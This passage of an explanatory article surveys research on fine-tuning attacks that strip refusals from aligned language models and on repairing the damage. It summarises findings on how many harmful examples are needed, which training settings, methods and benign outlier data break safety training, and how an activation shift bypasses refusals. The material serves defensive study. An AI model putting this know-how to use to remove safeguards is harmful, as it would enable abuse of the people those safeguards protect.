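# Realigning a language model after harmful fine-tuning

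## What is a mixed fine-tuning attack, and who can repair the model?

Realignment means repairing a language model after fine-tuning has damaged its safety training. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse harmful requests. Customers and outside developers often fine-tune these models by training them further on their own data for a particular job, such as writing database queries or summarising conversations. In a mixed fine-tuning attack, some of that data pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, so the resulting model does the job but also answers requests that it used to refuse. The attack is easy to miss because the person who wanted the model usually tests only how well it does the job.

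### Safety training, fine-tuning and prompt templates

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights. After its first training, a model will continue a harmful text as readily as any other text, so developers add safety training. They collect harmful requests, have people write or compare possible answers, and adjust the weights until a refusal ("I cannot assist with that") becomes the likely reply. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute the expense of safety training to human annotation, long training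 runs and the specialists who probe the model for gaps. Researchers call a model trained this way "aligned", which here means little more than that it refuses harmful requests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each consisting of an input and the answer the model should give. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory for a model with 65 billion weights, by Yang and colleagues' figure. To save memory, many experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA trains a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and adds their product, times a fixed scaling factor, to $W$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead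 of about 16.8 million. The trained matrices, called an adapter, fit in a small file. People can share the adapter separately from the model or merge it into the model's weights.

Software wraps each question to a chat model in a prompt template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn starts and where the answer should begin. The template often includes a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the service. The choice of template can change how safe a model looks. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, before anyone had attacked it. The model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of harmful prompts under a minimal template and to 1.7% under its native chat template.

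### The attack

The attacker fine-tunes an aligned model $M_0$ to produce an attacked model $M_a$. In the fine-tuning dataset, a fraction $p$ of the examples, called the harmful fraction, pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, and the rest are ordinary task examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the threat this way in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. They allow $p = 0$, which is ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful data.

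For a single example with input $x$ (the request inside its template) and target answer $y = y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training loss is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A token of the target answer adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, and that average has two parts:

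$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss for harmful and benign examples, with no term that marks an answer as harmful. This is the standard training procedure, so the attacker needs to control only the data.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless task, turning plain questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A training example might pair "How many customers live in Utah?" with `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE state = 'Utah';`. They first used 77,577 text-to-SQL examples, then repeated the run with 1,500 harmful question-answer pairs mixed in, which makes $p$ about 1.9%. They tested each model on 1,000 SQL questions and 700 harmful ones.

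| Model | SQL answers that match exactly | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SQL only | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SQL plus 1,500 harmful pairs | 80.0% | 59.5% |

Anyone choosing between the two fine-tuned models by their SQL scores would have picked the attacked one.

The weakness behind the attack has been public since the autumn of 2023. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 US cents. The share of test instructions that drew the worst harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 examples to attack eight open models from five organisations. The models broke safety rules on 0%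 to 25.5% of test questions before the attack and on at least 98% afterwards. In November, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used 340 examples to raise GPT-4's rate of harmful responses from 6.8% to 94.9%. General benchmark scores changed little in the *Shadow Alignment* and GPT-4 experiments. These attacks used only harmful examples, so $p$ was 1. A mixed attack adds task data, which gives other people a reason to want the model.

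### Two measurements and the goal of repair

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, since there are hundreds of them, but the grading rules differ between papers. Guo and colleagues used a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, took a majority vote among three judges and reported 0.84 agreement with human labels on a sample. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate counts only the 5s. Two models with a 20% rate in different papers may therefore behave quite differently. Comparisons are much more reliable between models in the same paper, tested with the same template and judge.

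The task score comes from the job's own metric. For SQL, this is usually exact match with a reference query, and for summaries it is word overlap with a reference summary. Neither metric requires a judge model.

A repair has to get both numbers right. Huang and colleagues call the two conditions resistance, meaning low harmfulness after fine-tuning, and stability, meaning about the same task performance with the defence as without it. For a repaired model $M_r$, a natural way to write the goal is

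$$\text{ASR}(M_r) \approx \text{ASR}(M_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Task}(M_r) \approx \text{Task}(M_a),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Either half is trivial by itself. Putting $M_0$ back into service restores every refusal and loses the SQL; leaving $M_a$ alone keeps the SQL and the harm. In the Llama-2 example the target is a model that scores about 80% on SQL and answers no harmful questions. The model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on SQL alone came within about a point of that, so the skill and the refusals can plainly coexist in one set of weights.

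That result also points to the simplest remedy, which is to discard the attacked model and fine-tune $M_0$ again on clean data. A defender who has the original weights and can trust the task data should probably try this first. Realignment is worth considering when the defender cannot tell the clean examples from the harmful ones, or never had the training data.

Both measurements can miss a repaired model that refuses harmless questions unrelated to its job. Such a model may even score better, because refusing more often can lower the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by also running general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension.

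### Who can make the repair

Realignment changes only the copy of the model it is applied to, so it requires someone who controls the copy that users reach and wants it to refuse harmful requests again. How the harmful data got into the fine-tuning set determines whether such a person exists and what resources they have.

| Situation | Who can repair | Original weights | Task data | Attacker's template |
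|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uploads data to a provider's fine-tuning service | The provider | Yes | The customer's upload, but no trusted test set | System prompts are in the upload, with nothing to mark the attacker's |
| Someone adopts a poisoned dataset, adapter or finished model | The adopter, or the company that hosts the model | Yes, if the original model is public and known | The poisoned dataset, or only the adopter's own examples | Usually unknown |
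| A well-meaning developer damages a model by accident | The developer | Yes | Training and test data | No attacker; the developer knows the template |
| An attacker runs a private copy of an open model | Only the attacker | Yes, but they do not help | Does not matter | Does not matter |

In a fine-tuning service, the customer sends examples and the provider trains and hosts the model, so the customer never has access to the weights. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Some customers may attack on purpose, and Huang and colleagues suggest that one motive is to make the provider legally liable for what its servers send out. They think harmful examples more often slip in because the customer did not or could not inspect the data. In either case, the provider chooses the training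 algorithm, can filter the upload (though filters miss some harmful examples), and can repair the model before the customer starts using it.

Providers have nonetheless not usually repeated safety training after each customer's job. Huang and colleagues explain that running the full safety dataset again for every request is expensive and could weaken the skill the customer wanted. The provider may not even be able to measure that loss of skill. Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that the provider has no reliable test data for the customer's task, so they have to switch off the task-score check in their own repair method.

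Someone who adopts another person's work has less information to use in repairing the model. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who distributes a training dataset or a LoRA adapter that promises a useful skill. It gives the victim's model that skill, but also harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues consider finished models on open platforms, which a hosting company might want to realign before offering them to the public. They assume that the company knows neither the attacker's method nor the attacker's data.

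The options for repair depend on what the victim received. A victim who receives a dataset can still inspect it and control the training. An adapter arrives already trained, but it is separate from the original weights, so removing it restores the aligned model exactly, without the skill the adapter added. A defender who receives a finished model must first work out which original it came from, and many repair methods cannot start without that original. The hidden template also makes repair harder. Guo and colleagues let the attacker train the harmful answers under a template of the attacker's own design, while the defender has to repair and test the model under a different one.

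Developers can also damage a model's safety training by accident. The University of Waterloo, in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, notes that software developers, companies and public bodies such as hospitals can all download open models and fine-tune them. A developer may use data that nobody has cleaned, but even clean data can do damage. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. They give the example of an educational chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original safety training and does not check it again. This developer has the original weights, the training data, a test set and the template, which is everything a repair could require, and mostly needs to find out that something is wrong.

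The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot repair a private copy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) adds that the companies behind open models do not know how people use them. Even a perfect realignment method would make no difference, because only the person who removed the refusals could apply it to their copy, and publishing a repaired version would not replace that copy.

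Developers of open models therefore have to ask what an attacker could do once the refusals are gone. OpenAI tested this in August 2025, before it released its open model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model as a skilled attacker would, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas, which helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's pretraining data. This filtering does not rely on refusals, so removing them does not undo it.

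### Before, during and after fine-tuning

Realignment is the last of three chances to defend a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. (*Surgery* (2026) counts four stages, because it separates the model's first training from its safety training.)

Defences that act before fine-tuning try to make the aligned model harder to damage. One example in Huang and colleagues' survey is Vaccine, a form of safety training meant to limit how far later fine-tuning can shift the model's internal activations. The original developer has to apply these defences without knowing what data the model will be fine-tuned on. They are the only kind that stays with the model when an attacker downloads it, although the attacker can keep training until they fail.

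During fine-tuning, a defender can filter the data, limit how far the weights move from the aligned model, or give suspicious examples less weight. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes one method that does the last of these, the Bayesian data scheduler, which weights each example by an estimate of how safe it is. Only the party that runs the training can use these methods, which includes a provider, a careful developer and a victim who adopted a dataset, but not someone who downloaded a finished model.

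After fine-tuning, a defender can try to detect the damage and repair it. In practice, detection comes first, and it requires testing the model on harmful requests as well as on its task. Repair works on the finished weights, so someone who adopts a model trained by others can still attempt it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes this kind of repair as treating fine-tuning as reversible damage. The hope is that enough of the aligned model survives in the attacked one, or in a stored copy of the original, to restore the refusals without retraining the whole model.

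## How much harmful data does it take to break refusals?

A few hundred harmful question-answer pairs are usually enough to break a model's refusals, even when they make up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, and for some models 13 are enough. Beyond a few hundred, extra pairs do little damage. The number needed depends on the model, the task data mixed with the harmful pairs, and how much training changes the weights.

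### Five models and five tasks

The SQL experiment described above is part of a larger study by Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned five aligned chat models separately on each of five tasks: writing SQL, distinguishing human-written abstracts from AI-polished ones, turning English into Bash commands, summarising messenger chats (from the SAMSum dataset), and flagging toxic prompts. For every combination of model and task, they added 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and made one pass through the data (one epoch).

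When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on SQL data, its attack success rate rose from 0.0% with clean data to 2.2% with 100 harmful pairs, 53.1% with 500, and 59.5% with 1,500. Its SQL score stayed between 78.9% and 80.1% throughout. The 500 harmful pairs made up only 0.6% of about 78,000 examples, so a random check of 100 examples would more likely than not have found no harmful pairs.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after 100 / 500 / 1,500 harmful pairs.

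| Task (clean training examples) | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL (77,577) | 51.1 / 63.8 / 62.0 | 2.2 / 53.1 / 59.5 | 2.7 / 57.1 / 57.7 | 45.4 / 50.5 / 54.7 | 48.7 / 57.7 / 52.8 |
| AI-text detection (29,790) | 39.3 / 62.1 / 64.0 | 0.1 / 11.6 / 56.4 | 0.6 / 45.4 / 56.4 | 47.3 / 57.3 / 52.9 | 40.9 / 47.4 / 51.3 |
| Bash commands (26,797) | 42.0 / 61.7 / 63.7 | 6.0 / 56.3 / 62.0 | 2.4 / 62.3 / 61.9 | 44.6 / 54.9 / 56.4 | 43.1 / 51.7 / 52.4 |
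| Chat summaries (14,732) | 10.4 / 48.1 / 62.9 | 1.3 / 6.6 / 40.6 | 1.1 / 21.7 / 57.1 | 30.0 / 51.6 / 54.6 | 24.0 / 50.0 / 52.6 |
| Toxicity detection (5,082) | 34.6 / 63.6 / 60.7 | 0.4 / 46.4 / 58.9 | 1.0 / 61.0 / 57.6 | 35.1 / 55.4 / 56.4 | 43.0 / 54.4 / 54.1 |

The two Llama 2 models withstood 100 pairs on every task, but in most cases their refusals broke down somewhere between 100 and 500 pairs. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen were less resistant, and 100 pairs took them to between 34% and 52% on every task except chat summaries.

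Yang and colleagues state that 1,500 pairs pushed the share of harmful questions answered above 50% for every dataset and model. One of their 25 results is an exception: Llama 2 7B trained on chat summaries reached only 40.6%. The same model answered only 6.6% after 500 pairs, so the choice of task can delay the damage considerably.

The harmful pairs barely changed the score on four of the tasks, but they lowered it on toxicity detection. Gemma 2B's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 78.7% to 40.4% with 500 pairs, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 75.1% to 57.9% with 1,500. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, in which 1,500 harmful pairs make up 23% of the examples. The content of the task may matter too, because the model has to label toxic prompts and the harmful pairs teach it to answer them. A developer who tested toxicity detection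 would have had some warning.

### Where the damage levels off

In seven of the 25 combinations, 1,500 pairs produced slightly less harm than 500. Harm also plateaued in other experiments that used much higher fractions of harmful data. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) gave the raw version of Llama 2 7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples. The task was SST2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. *Safety Anchor* (2026) has comparable measurements for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Neither set of results below includes a defence.

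| Harmful fraction | Llama 2 7B: harmful answers | Llama 2 7B: task accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 95.9% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 76.7% | 95.2% | 66.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 95.1% | 68.7% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.4% | 95.2% | 70.1% | 95.1% |
| 0.3 | – | – | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 93.7% | – | – |

Raising the harmful fraction from 0.05 to 0.5 added only 3.5 points for Llama 2. The papers used different judges, so comparing the plateaus in the two tables does not show which attack was stronger.

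The model was probably never very safe, which would explain the 52.3% in the top row better than damage from the harmless film reviews. In another run, Huang and colleagues trained the model on the school mathematics problems of a benchmark called GSM8K, with harmful examples making up one-fifth of the data. They set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) so low that the model learned almost nothing and solved only 4.3% of the problems. This nearly unchanged model still gave harmful answers to 52.8% of the test questions, about the same as after clean training.

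Its safety training had used 5,000 BeaverTails answers marked as safe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many such answers are neutral replies rather than refusals. They may therefore have taught the model little about refusing. Yang and colleagues used Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B, which started at 0.0%. The *Antidote* figures are good evidence that the damage levels off, but they don't reliably show how much clean data harms a well-aligned model.

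A model can lose most of its refusal behaviour even when the plateau is below 100%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the ability to refuse directly when 10% of their fine-tuning data (500 examples) was harmful.

### Thirteen harmful examples and no task data

The smallest successful attack in this group used no task data. Zhang and colleagues collected 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a compliant answer, and varied how many they used. Fine-tuning with LoRA on one example per category, 13 in total, was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B much less safe. The scores stopped changing at about five per category, or 65 examples.

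Zhang and colleagues tried six training methods on Gemma 2 9B, and only odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) broke its refusals. ORPO combines the ordinary next-token loss with a term that rewards the model for preferring one answer to another, and in an attack the preferred answer is the compliant one. ORPO needed more examples than LoRA but did more damage in the end. A model that still refuses after the usual LoRA attack may therefore stop refusing when attacked with a different training method.

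The four models mostly kept their general abilities. Their average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and physical common sense was 74.7 before the attack and 73.6 after ORPO. LoRA lowered the average more, to 68.5, and Llama 3.1 fell from 76.4 to 67.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to a slight decline in following instructions.

These results show how little harmful data can undo safety training, but they are not a direct estimate of how much a mixed attack would need. When $p = 1$, every update teaches compliance. In a mixed attack, the task data also produces updates, which can counteract the harmful ones or add to them.

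### Count, fraction, learning rate and epochs

Thirteen examples broke Llama 3.1, while 100 barely affected Llama 2. The missing task data is only one possible reason, because the training settings also differed. A rough calculation helps to separate the causes. Suppose a dataset has $N$ examples, of which $H = pN$ are harmful, and the software processes them in batches of $B$. Training for $E$ epochs takes $EN/B$ updates. Each update moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient of the loss, and the harmful examples supply a share $p$ of that gradient. Over the whole run, the push from the harmful data is about

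$$\eta \cdot p \cdot \frac{EN}{B} \cdot g = \frac{\eta E H}{B} \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient on harmful examples. The fraction has dropped out, leaving the count. Diluting 500 harmful pairs in ten times as much task data does not weaken their total push, because the training also takes ten times as many updates. The calculation assumes that $g$ stays constant, and it ignores both the effect of the task data and the way common optimisers rescale each update, so it is only a guide.

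Training settings can explain why 13 examples were enough. Zhang and colleagues trained for five epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and Yang and colleagues for one epoch at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Ignoring batch size, each harmful example in the smaller attack therefore had about 50 times as much effect on the weights, so 13 examples were roughly equivalent to 650 in the larger attack. That is slightly more than the 500 that broke Llama 2 on most tasks. The models also differed, so the agreement may be partly luck.

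In the *Antidote* experiments, 200 harmful examples among 1,000 gave a harmful score of 76.9%, and 250 among 5,000 gave 76.7%, even though the harmful fraction was four times higher in the smaller dataset. With the fraction held at 0.2, increasing the number of harmful examples from 20 to 1,000 raised the score from 65.5% to 79.4%. The first two scores are weak evidence that the fraction doesn't matter, because both are close to the plateau, where it could have made little difference.

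The number of harmful pairs does not fully explain the results either. Yang and colleagues used 500 pairs and the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for all five tasks, but the rates for Llama 2 7B ranged from 6.6% to 56.3%. The differences do not follow the harmful fraction, since chat summaries had the lowest rate even though their fraction, 3.3%, was five times that of SQL. Nor do they follow the length of training, since the toxicity run was the shortest and still reached 46.4%. Something about the task data must also matter, at least for a model whose refusals are close to breaking. Mistral was well past that point, and its five rates ranged only from 50.5% to 57.3%.

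**Learning rate.** Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K at several learning rates, with 1,000 harmful examples among the 5,000 used for training. At $10^{-7}$, the model barely changed. At $10^{-6}$, its harmful score rose to 70.3% and its mathematics accuracy to 14.0%. At $10^{-5}$, they reached 80.1% and 23.1%, and higher rates changed neither much. A low learning rate limited the harm, but no rate they tested taught the model mathematics without weakening its refusals.

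**Epochs.** One epoch on the same data, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, gave a harmful score of 76.5%, and 40 epochs gave 78.7%, so with 1,000 harmful examples, one epoch was enough to do nearly all the damage. The formula suggests that the number of epochs should matter more when there are few harmful examples or the learning rate is low, but this experiment tested neither case.

### Newer and larger models

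Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and have fewer than 14 billion weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether later models do better. It was the source of the August 2026 news, publicised by the University of Waterloo, that people can strip the safeguards from open models without making them less capable. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3 models and five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For most attacks, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

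Each of the 21 models had at least one such result with a harmfulness score above 0.74. The score, from 0 to 1, takes into account how specific and convincing an answer is, so 0.74 does not mean the model answered 74% of the requests. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Hossain and colleagues discarded attacks whose damage to ability exceeded the 10% limit. Their results therefore show that each model can be made harmful while remaining capable, which is what matters if the attacker is competent, but not that fine-tuning on harmful data usually leaves ability intact. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

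Larger models were no safer in preliminary runs with only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. More data made the attack slightly more effective. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from 64 harmful examples to 3,000 raised the highest scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

The main attacks in *TamperBench* used only harmful data, because someone with a private copy of a model has no need to hide that data. A weaker version, closer to a mixed attack, used 2% harmful data and at most 64 updates. It brought Qwen3-8B to 0.56 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.39, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the full LoRA attack. Because the weaker version reduced both the share of harmful data and the length of training, these results don't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

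### Damage from harmless data

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contains no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found this earlier when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca instructions. Yang and colleagues found that clean Bash data raised Mistral 7B's attack success rate from 11.7% to 21.3%, though clean toxicity data lowered it to 9.6%. The attack success rates of the two Llama 2 models stayed at or below 1.3% after clean training.

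The choice of harmless examples can make a far larger difference. Guan and colleagues picked 100 statistical outliers (examples unlike the rest of their dataset) from each of two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. None of the examples contained harmful content. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set and had GPT-4 grade its answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Average harm, Alpaca | Average harm, Dolly |
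|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The outliers therefore did about as much damage as the harmful examples. A content filter is also unlikely to flag them. Training on the Alpaca outliers also lowered the model's general conversational ability from 5.40 to 3.85, but training on random Alpaca examples (3.61) or the whole Alpaca dataset (3.92) lowered it about as much.

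Few people would adopt a model trained on 100 assorted examples, so Guan and colleagues also tested a 2,000-example Dolly dataset in which 1%, or about 20 examples, were outliers. The model became significantly more harmful than with random data. Smaller batches made the damage worse, as the formula above predicts. Developers with little computing power often have to use small batches, so they may run a higher risk.

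Even ordinary examples were enough to break refusals in a different model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 that its researchers had themselves aligned using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, was initially 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 67.0%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 67.9%. Guan and colleagues also used HEx-PHI requests, but found that 100 random Alpaca examples had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two studies used different models and training procedures, and Meta's safety training was probably also much more thorough than a research team's. Both models had looked safe before fine-tuning, so a low initial attack success rate is weak evidence of how much further training the refusals will survive.

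## Why do refusals fail while the task skill survives?

Refusals fail because the harmful examples train the model to comply, while nothing in the dataset trains it to refuse. The task skill survives because the same training run teaches it. But the training loss alone doesn't explain why a few hundred examples are enough, or why the model also complies with harmful requests outside the dataset. To find out, researchers have studied the first words of the model's answers, its internal activations and its weights. The evidence so far suggests that an attacked model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently, but that this difference no longer reliably makes it refuse.

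### What the loss rewards

No example in a mixed dataset has a refusal as its target, so training does not penalize an update that improves the SQL but weakens refusals. Learning to comply also need not interfere with the task, because database questions and harmful requests look so different that one set of weights can handle both. Yang and colleagues' task scores are consistent with this on every task except toxicity detection, which itself involves harmful text.

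Harmful examples on one subject also weaken refusals on others. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on three sets of 300 harmful examples. After training on general harmful examples, the model complied with 92% to 98% of requests in three tests of malicious code. Examples about cyberattacks weakened refusals less on all three tests. The loss explains why a model learns to answer the requests it trains on, but the spread to other subjects suggests that refusals on many subjects depend on something they share.

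### Shallow alignment

One possible explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and call it shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If those words determine the rest of the reply, an attacker needs to change very little to stop the refusals.

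To measure how deep the training goes, they gave the same harmful requests and harmful answers to an aligned model and to its base model, the version from before safety training. At each position $k$ in the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

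This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the models assign the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

Two experiments on the opening words of a reply support this reading. The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the researchers started the aligned model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with the first forty tokens, 57.0%.

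Safety training puts little pressure on the model to change anything after the opening of a reply. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers it writes itself. Once it starts nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes that part.

Shallow alignment would also explain the speed of the attack. An aligned model gives the first tokens of a compliant answer a very low probability, so those tokens produce the largest losses and the largest updates. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions differed most from the aligned model's at the first few tokens.

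The researchers then changed the loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's, with a much weaker constraint on the rest. Fine-tuning on the same harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. In separate runs on harmless data, the constraint lowered the SQL score only from 99.1% to 98.5%, although accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. This experiment is better evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the damage largely disappeared.

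Shallowness is probably not the whole explanation, though. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then got the model to continue it only 2.8% of the time, so the refusals were much deeper. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break them, although in several cases it did less damage than before.

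Tian and colleagues found damage beyond the opening words of a response. After fine-tuning their coding model on harmful cyberattack examples, they measured how likely it was to begin a refusal to each of 110 harmful requests. For 32 of the requests the probability was at least 0.9, yet the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. In the Llama 2 base model, a refusal opening had almost always led to a safe answer. The base model had learned this link before any safety training, and the attack apparently weakened it too.

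They also tried protecting only the first position of the answer during harmful fine-tuning. Across five models and three tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 95.08% to 71.91%. Also training on complete refusals lowered it to 23.05%, whereas adding only the first word of a refusal left it at 61.68%. These results do not contradict the 4.6% above, because protecting one position is a weaker safeguard than protecting five, and the harmful data differed. They show that a model can keep much of its tendency to begin a refusal and still not finish one.

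The depth of a model's refusals also depends on its training, and current training commonly leaves them shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staging the training differently made DPO suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an answer.

### The harmful direction

A model computes its next token in stages. Each layer turns every token of the input into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Yang and colleagues define the harmful direction as the average activation that harmful prompts produce at the last token of the prompt, at a chosen layer $L$:

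$$d_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h_L(x),$$

where $D$ is a set of harmful prompts and $h_L(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. Harmless prompts give a second average, $d_{\text{benign}}$, in the same way. Strictly, each is an average position, and the difference between them is what points from one kind of prompt to the other. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, such as layer 21 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

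To test whether these averages affect refusals, they took harmful prompts that they had not used to compute them and shifted each prompt's activation:

$$h_L'(x) = h_L(x) + d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{harm}}.$$

The weights stayed the same. Gemma 2B went from answering 4.57% of harmful questions to answering 80.43%, and Llama 2 7B went from 0% to 72.57%. Mistral 7B reached 82.00% and Qwen 7B reached 77.28%. Llama 2 13B was the most resistant of the five models, at 45.28%.

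This is evidence of causation in aligned models, because changing one activation per prompt was enough to turn most refusals into answers. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would make the evidence stronger, since any large disturbance might break some refusals. All five models were aligned, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning moves activations in the same way or breaks refusals in some other way. Yang and colleagues assume the former, and their repair method, selective weight restoration, is meant to return the harmful direction to its original position.

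### Harmful requests remain distinguishable after fine-tuning

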